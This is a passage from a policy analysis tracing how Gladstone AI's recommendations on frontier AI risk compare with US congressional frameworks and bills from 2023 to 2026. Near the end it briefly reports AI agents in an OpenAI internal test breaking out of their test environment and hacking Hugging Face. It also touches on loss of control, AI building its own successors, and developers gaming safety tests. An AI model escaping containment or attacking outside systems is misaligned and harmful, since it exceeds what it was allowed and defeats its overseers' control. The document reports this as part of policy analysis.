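| Criminal penalties | Crimes for the worst licensing violations; possible jail for publishing weights | "Consequences", with no mention of prison | Softer in tone |
| Ban on publishing weights | The government urgently considers one | No mention | Unclear |
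| Emergency powers | The agency can halt work | No mention | Unclear |
| Whistleblower protection | Absent from TIME's account | Strong protection | More prominent |
| Open hearings | Absent from TIME's account | Hearings on licensing and liability | More prominent |

Companies put their most attractive proposals in a press release, and the guide itself may discuss the others, so the entries marked "unclear" do not mean that Gladstone had changed its mind. Its online summary in March had also left out the compute cap and the ban on publishing weights. Whatever the guide contains, the firm chose not to advertise its two most contentious proposals to Congress. This was sensible lobbying, given that Greg Allen thought the training ban's chances were poor.

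Gladstone AI also said the guide highlights how closely its recommendations align with "proposed legislative frameworks", but the announcement does not name the frameworks. The claim is plausible for licensing, but Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed licensing before Gladstone did, so the match does not show that the senators were following the company's advice.

The firm called the series "objective", a description that deserves some caution because Gladstone sells AI training and consulting, mostly to the government, and the March plan recommended that the government spend heavily on training officials in AI. However, the announcement says that Gladstone avoids money from venture capitalists and donors, and the brothers' background would more naturally have put them on the industry's side. Edouard Harris said they had begun their investigation somewhat sceptical of regulating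 frontier AI and that the laboratory insiders had changed their minds. They had been briefing officials on the dangers since 2021, but they could have feared the technology and still doubted that regulators would handle it well.

The announcement does not name any member of Congress or committee that had received a briefing. It describes the Harrises' audience as senior officials and "global AI policy decision-makers", which may or may not include legislators.

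### A report on a national project

The brothers published their next large report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, in April 2025, without Beall's name on it. It examines what it would take for the United States to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as a national project (Harris and Harris, 2025).

The 2024 report treated security as one of several subjects for a regulator, but the 2025 report put it first. According to the contents page, eighteen pages cover data centres, including physical attacks, compromised hardware, power supplies and side channels (ways of stealing information from a machine's physical traces, such as its power use). Another eight cover the model developers, including their staff and computer networks. A section on AI control follows, so the Harrises were still worried about losing control of a system.

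The later sections concern who would own the project, who would pay for it and how to handle spies. A national project raises different questions for Congress than licensing private companies does, starting with money. It also assumes that somebody will build superintelligence, and the cap in the 2024 plan was an attempt to avoid that assumption. Someone could consistently support both plans if they think the race will happen anyway and would rather it happen inside a secure facility.

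Harris and Harris published a redacted version and randomised the length of the redactions so that nobody could guess the missing words from the size of the gap. This may be prudent in a document about how to attack a data centre, but it means the public must take some of the evidence on trust, as with the anonymous interviews behind the 2024 report. Officials and legislators might see more, but only if the authors show it to them.

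### Beall before the House committee on China

Beall testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025 as president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The other witnesses were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank. According to the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, introduced Beall as a co-founder of Gladstone AI, but nobody at the hearing mentioned the 2024 report. The transcript does not reproduce Beall's written statement, which may cite the report.

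He told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was with China for commercial, military and political advantage. The second, towards superintelligence, was "humanity against time", because people might lose control of what they built. He wanted America to win the first through "deregulation and acceleration", among other things, and to approach the second aware of that risk.

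The distinction between the two races let Beall offer something to members who wanted speed and to members who wanted caution, but it is hard to maintain. The same companies run both races with the same chips, and a larger model built to beat a Chinese competitor is also a step towards superintelligence. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, saw the difficulty and asked the other two witnesses whether safety would slow development. Mahnken said it could. Clark said there had been no trade-off so far and compared safety features to airbags, which help sell cars.

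Beall had already given a partial answer when he told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that what matters is how fast each country moves relative to the other. If Washington slows China down by keeping advanced chips from it, he argued, American companies can take some care without losing their lead. The argument depends on effective export controls, and Beall said the existing ones had large gaps. He cited an estimate that smugglers had moved 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China the year before.

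His main request for new safeguards was a classified programme to test models for "loss of control risk and weaponization risk", the two headings of the 2024 report. The programme would inform Congress but not prohibit anything, so it was a much smaller request than a licensing agency. Keeping the test questions secret would also make it harder for developers to game the tests, a problem Gladstone had warned about in 2024.

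**Open models.** Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Beall about espionage and leaks. He told her that Congress had to decide how capable a model must be before it is "not okay" to publish it. The 2024 report, which he co-authored, had raised the possibility of jail for publishing such models and had stressed misuse by anyone who downloads one. He did not mention jail to the committee, and he now argued that Chinese developers download American weights and build on them with the chips they already have, which undermines the export controls.

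Beall's other suggestions were also milder versions of the report's plan. The report had called for a treaty and an international agency, while he proposed a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. He told LaHood that, ideally, federal guardrails would override state laws, because thousands of separate state bills would slow American companies. He argued that light rules now could prevent heavy ones later, like those he said had stifled nuclear power after an accident. In his spoken testimony he did not propose licences, a new agency or a limit on training.

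Several things could explain the change. The committee exists to deal with China, and a witness normally talks about what a committee can do. Republicans now controlled the White House and both chambers, and the new administration had cancelled President Biden's reporting rules. Beall also had a new employer. He may have thought that a testing programme could pass but a compute cap could not.

Members responded more warmly to Beall than they ever had publicly to the report. Johnson guessed that the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, said Beall's testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats the country faced. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and requested written answers because her time had run out.

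Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked where the red line was. Beall said it was the point where an AI system could take over research and development and build its own successors. He said the danger starts there and the government has to be testing systems by then. Moran replied that he "absolutely" agreed. He is the clearest example of a member of Congress accepting a warning from a Gladstone author, although he was responding to a witness and may never have seen the report.

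Beall returned to the House in April 2026 for the Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on AI. By then other people were pursuing the electoral strategy he had tried in 2024, with far more money. Public First Action, a separate non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and stronger oversight, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It has ties to three PACs, one supporting Republicans, one supporting Democrats and one bipartisan. Its organisers attributed the surge in donations to a backlash against super PACs that AI industry supporters had set up to defeat candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic, one of the companies whose employees Gladstone had interviewed, gave $20 million at the start, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that it had given nothing since.

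## What Congress wrote afterwards

Greg Allen, the think-tank expert in TIME's exclusive, said on the day the Gladstone report came out that its best-known proposal, a ban on large training runs, was "extremely unlikely to be adopted". He thought the government would probably not change its approach "absent some kind of exogenous shock". He also doubted that American law could contain open-source AI, though he sympathised with the worry that open models make the risks harder for policymakers to manage.

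Allen had some knowledge of the Senate from taking part in the national security forum that Schumer's group held in December 2023, and he has been right about the law so far. By early December 2026, Congress had not capped training runs, required developers to hold licences or banned the publication of weights. But members had written versions of several of Gladstone's ideas, and those documents are the best available evidence of whether the report influenced them.

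### A licensing plan from 2023

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published their one-page framework in September 2023, while Gladstone was still conducting interviews. According to the text on Blumenthal's Senate website, they wanted an independent body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4. They also wanted companies to be liable for harm, and export controls to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. All three ideas were among the main proposals in Gladstone's report, which came out about six months later.

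The senators' plan was broader than Gladstone's in some ways. It would also require licences for models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, and the new body would monitor AI's effect on employment. The plan included conflict-of-interest rules to stop companies from capturing the regulator, a danger that Zvi later criticised Gladstone for neglecting. It did not propose a compute cap or a ban on publishing weights.

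### The Senate roadmap and the House report

Schumer's Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group issued its roadmap on 15 May 2024, nine weeks after Gladstone published. The roadmap's largest request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, a figure the group took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body.

On catastrophic risk, the four senators mostly asked other committees to study the issues. They noted that experts had suggested regulating models by the amount of computation used, but they encouraged committees to consider rules based on what a system can do. They asked committees to define AGI and estimate how likely it was and how much danger it posed. They also wanted committees to examine security mechanisms built into high-end chips, which overlaps with Gladstone's idea of chips that reveal large training runs.

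One passage in the senators' roadmap could lead to a rule as strict as Gladstone's proposed ban on publishing weights. The senators asked committees to decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Energy Department handles secret nuclear data. A developer could not lawfully publish a classified model. But the senators did not specify which models might qualify, and elsewhere they asked only for an investigation of the choice between open and closed release.

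The House task force, chaired by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and co-chaired by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published its report in December 2024. The task force favoured small steps and reliance on the regulators that already oversee each industry, which is hard to reconcile with a powerful new AI agency. It also found little evidence at the time for restricting open models. Neither position was necessarily a response to Gladstone, since both debates were well under way before March 2024.

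### The 2025 bill

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025, when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that President Biden's cancelled order had used. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to pass a law to adopt it. Gladstone wanted its proposed agency to set the limits itself, so that they could keep up with the technology.

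Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, but the bill has no specific rules for protecting them once the department has them.

Its vocabulary is very close to Gladstone's. The "adverse AI incidents" that the programme would test for include "a loss-of-control scenario" and "a risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary or terrorist group. The definition of loss of control could cover an ordinary software fault, because it includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators".

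The bill would also require the secretary to suggest ways of monitoring AI hardware and to prepare options for superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. It went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no later action, and a search found none.

### The bills of 2026

Congress produced many more AI safety proposals in 2026. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it should not pass as written because it would override too many state laws. The draft grew into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July.

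WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to audit AI developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan later rewrote the bill so that states could keep stricter laws, and Obernolte had not joined the new version by early December.

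On 23 July, Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had agreed with Mark Beall about AI systems that build their own successors. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the act would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to be able to shut these systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

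The two strictest bills came after the November elections. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Two weeks later, on 3 December, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Trahan's revised bill and judges SAFE AI the strongest. That bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the commerce secretary block a dangerous release, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

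SAFE AI also contains the nearest thing to Gladstone's compute cap. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Computing power is one such input, so the office could in principle limit it. Gladstone wanted Congress to outlaw training above a set amount of computing power, whereas this bill would let officials decide whether to have limits at all. Most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

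Senate leaders were negotiating separately. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing government auditors, a duty of care for developers and a role for the federal courts in blocking unsafe models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

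| Proposal | Main power | Status in early December 2026, or last known |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits, and suspension of dangerous development | Introduced in July; Trahan has since revised it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Orders to slow or shut down a system | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban on superintelligence, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Permanent ban on developing or deploying it | Announced on 3 September; not introduced by mid-September |
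| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal guidelines for controlling AI agents | Announced on 9 September; not introduced by mid-September |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Duty of care and government testing | Talks stalled in late September |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards and power to block release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Announced on 3 December |

Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Chip controls may have a better chance than the rest, because members want to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the House leaders of both parties supported this. One of these proposals, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

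### How the documents compare with the report

In the table below, "adopted" means a document contains substantially the same measure, wherever the idea came from. "Partly adopted" covers weaker versions and requests to study a measure. The last column combines several bills, and no single bill contains everything listed.

| Gladstone's recommendation | Framework, 2023 | Senate roadmap, 2024 | House report, 2024 | S. 2938, 2025 | Bills of 2026 |
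|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Adopted | Absent | Absent | Partly adopted | Adopted for release in MONITOR |
| New regulator | Adopted | Absent | Rejected | Partly adopted | Adopted in MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER |
| Compute cap | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly adopted in SAFE AI |
| Ban on publishing weights | Absent | Partly adopted | Rejected | Partly adopted | Unclear |
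| Chip export controls and monitoring | Adopted | Partly adopted | Unclear | Partly adopted | Adopted in separate chip bills |
| Liability | Adopted | Partly adopted | Unclear | Absent | Adopted in SAFE AI |
| Emergency powers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly adopted | Adopted in FRONTIER, SAFE AI and Kill Switch |
| Safety research and standards | Absent | Adopted | Partly adopted | Partly adopted | Partly adopted in SAFE AI |

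A label like "licensing" leaves out a lot of detail. In TIME's paraphrase, Gladstone wanted frontier companies to get government permission to train and deploy models above a threshold. That would give the regulator two chances to refuse, one before the company spent money on training and another before the public could use the model.

The 2023 framework has "Licensing Regime" in its heading, but the sentence beneath it says companies should "register with an independent oversight body", which can mean little more than filling in a form. The next sentence is stricter and would require companies to maintain risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting to meet the licensing requirements. The framework does not say whether a company would need the licence before it began training.

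The roadmap recommends that committees develop a framework for deciding when the government should require "pre-deployment evaluation of AI models", but it does not propose licences. An evaluation produces information, but a regulator needs some further power to act on it.

Under S. 2938, "No person may deploy an advanced artificial intelligence system" unless the developer takes part in the programme and supplies what the secretary requests. The bill sets no pass mark, so a company whose model did badly in the tests would receive a formal report and could still release it. "Licensing requirements" appear later, in a list of things the secretary should recommend to Congress within 360 days.

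FRONTIER would also use licences, but for auditors rather than AI developers. MONITOR is closer to Gladstone's plan. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would require approval before a model can be released, which covers deployment but not necessarily training. Of all these texts, only the 2023 framework and MONITOR would clearly require a frontier developer to have a licence.

### Why a resemblance is weak evidence

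The framework, the roadmap and S. 2938 do not mention Gladstone or its State Department study. This was inevitable for the framework, and it means little for S. 2938 because bills seldom name the studies behind them. The omission is more significant in the roadmap, which cites the recommendations of two national security commissions and asks the executive branch to send Congress "the results from any AI-related studies". The State Department had by then held such a study for eleven weeks. The search for citations did not cover the House report or the full texts of the 2026 bills, so one of them could still contain a reference.

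S. 2938 shares terms such as "loss of control" and "weaponization" with the Gladstone report, but these were common in AI policy by 2025, and a drafter could have picked them up in many places. There is clearer evidence that SB 53, a California law, influenced the June 2026 draft. Bullock found that the draft had taken some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from the law.

In June 2025 Beall asked a House committee for a classified programme to test models for loss of control and weaponization, and three months later Hawley and Blumenthal proposed classified testing for both. Given that sequence, Beall, or someone who agreed with him, could plausibly have influenced their bill. But he was speaking to a different chamber, and the senators had other precedents to draw on, including the 2024 roadmap, which had supported funding for AI testbeds and evaluation tools at the Energy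 Department's National Nuclear Security Administration.

The other matches also have more obvious sources. Sam Altman had recommended a licensing agency to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. In June 2026 the administration had used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock called this a de facto licensing regime.

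Outside groups also wanted much the same things. On 16 September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate asking for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. The coalition based its case on that summer's incidents and on whistleblowers' accounts. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, modelled her plan for licensing AI companies on the supervision of national banks, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reported.

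The Gladstone report may still have had a less visible influence. An aide who read it in 2024, for example, might have found a licensing bill less strange in 2026. This cannot be confirmed from the documents, and the senators who spoke to SAN in 2024 did not credit the report with changing their minds.

### Was 2026 the shock Allen had in mind?

Several events in 2026 changed what members were willing to propose. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded her to support the draft with Obernolte. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days later. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning about extinction, and the heads of leading laboratories called for slower development. Gold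 (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Coxon's warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers.

The bills' sponsors pointed to these events. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies were writing their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and experts' warnings. The release does not mention Gladstone.

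In 2024 Gladstone had to rely largely on theory and anonymous interviews to argue that developers could lose control of AI. By the autumn of 2026 a member of Congress could cite an attack that OpenAI itself had disclosed. The attack was better evidence than Gladstone had that a developer could fail to contain its own system, though it did not show that AI would cause a catastrophe.

Lawmakers sometimes had difficulty turning the incident into law. Broadband Breakfast noted that the Kill Switch Act covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover a similar breach.

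Whether this was Allen's "exogenous shock" depends on how much change he expected a shock to bring. He had in mind the government starting to forbid large training runs. None of the documents compared here from before 2026 contained such a limit. After the incidents, one bipartisan draft would let officials impose something like it, and Sanders and Casar wanted to ban superintelligence outright. That fits his view that only a shock would make such limits possible, although AI executives' calls for a slower pace may have mattered as much as the incidents.

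The shock did not change President Donald Trump's position. In September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said existing powers over technology companies were sufficient. Democrats won both chambers in November, but National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that gridlock is still possible. Trump's veto, the 60 votes needed for most Senate legislation and disagreements among Democrats could keep many AI proposals from becoming law before the 2028 election cycle.
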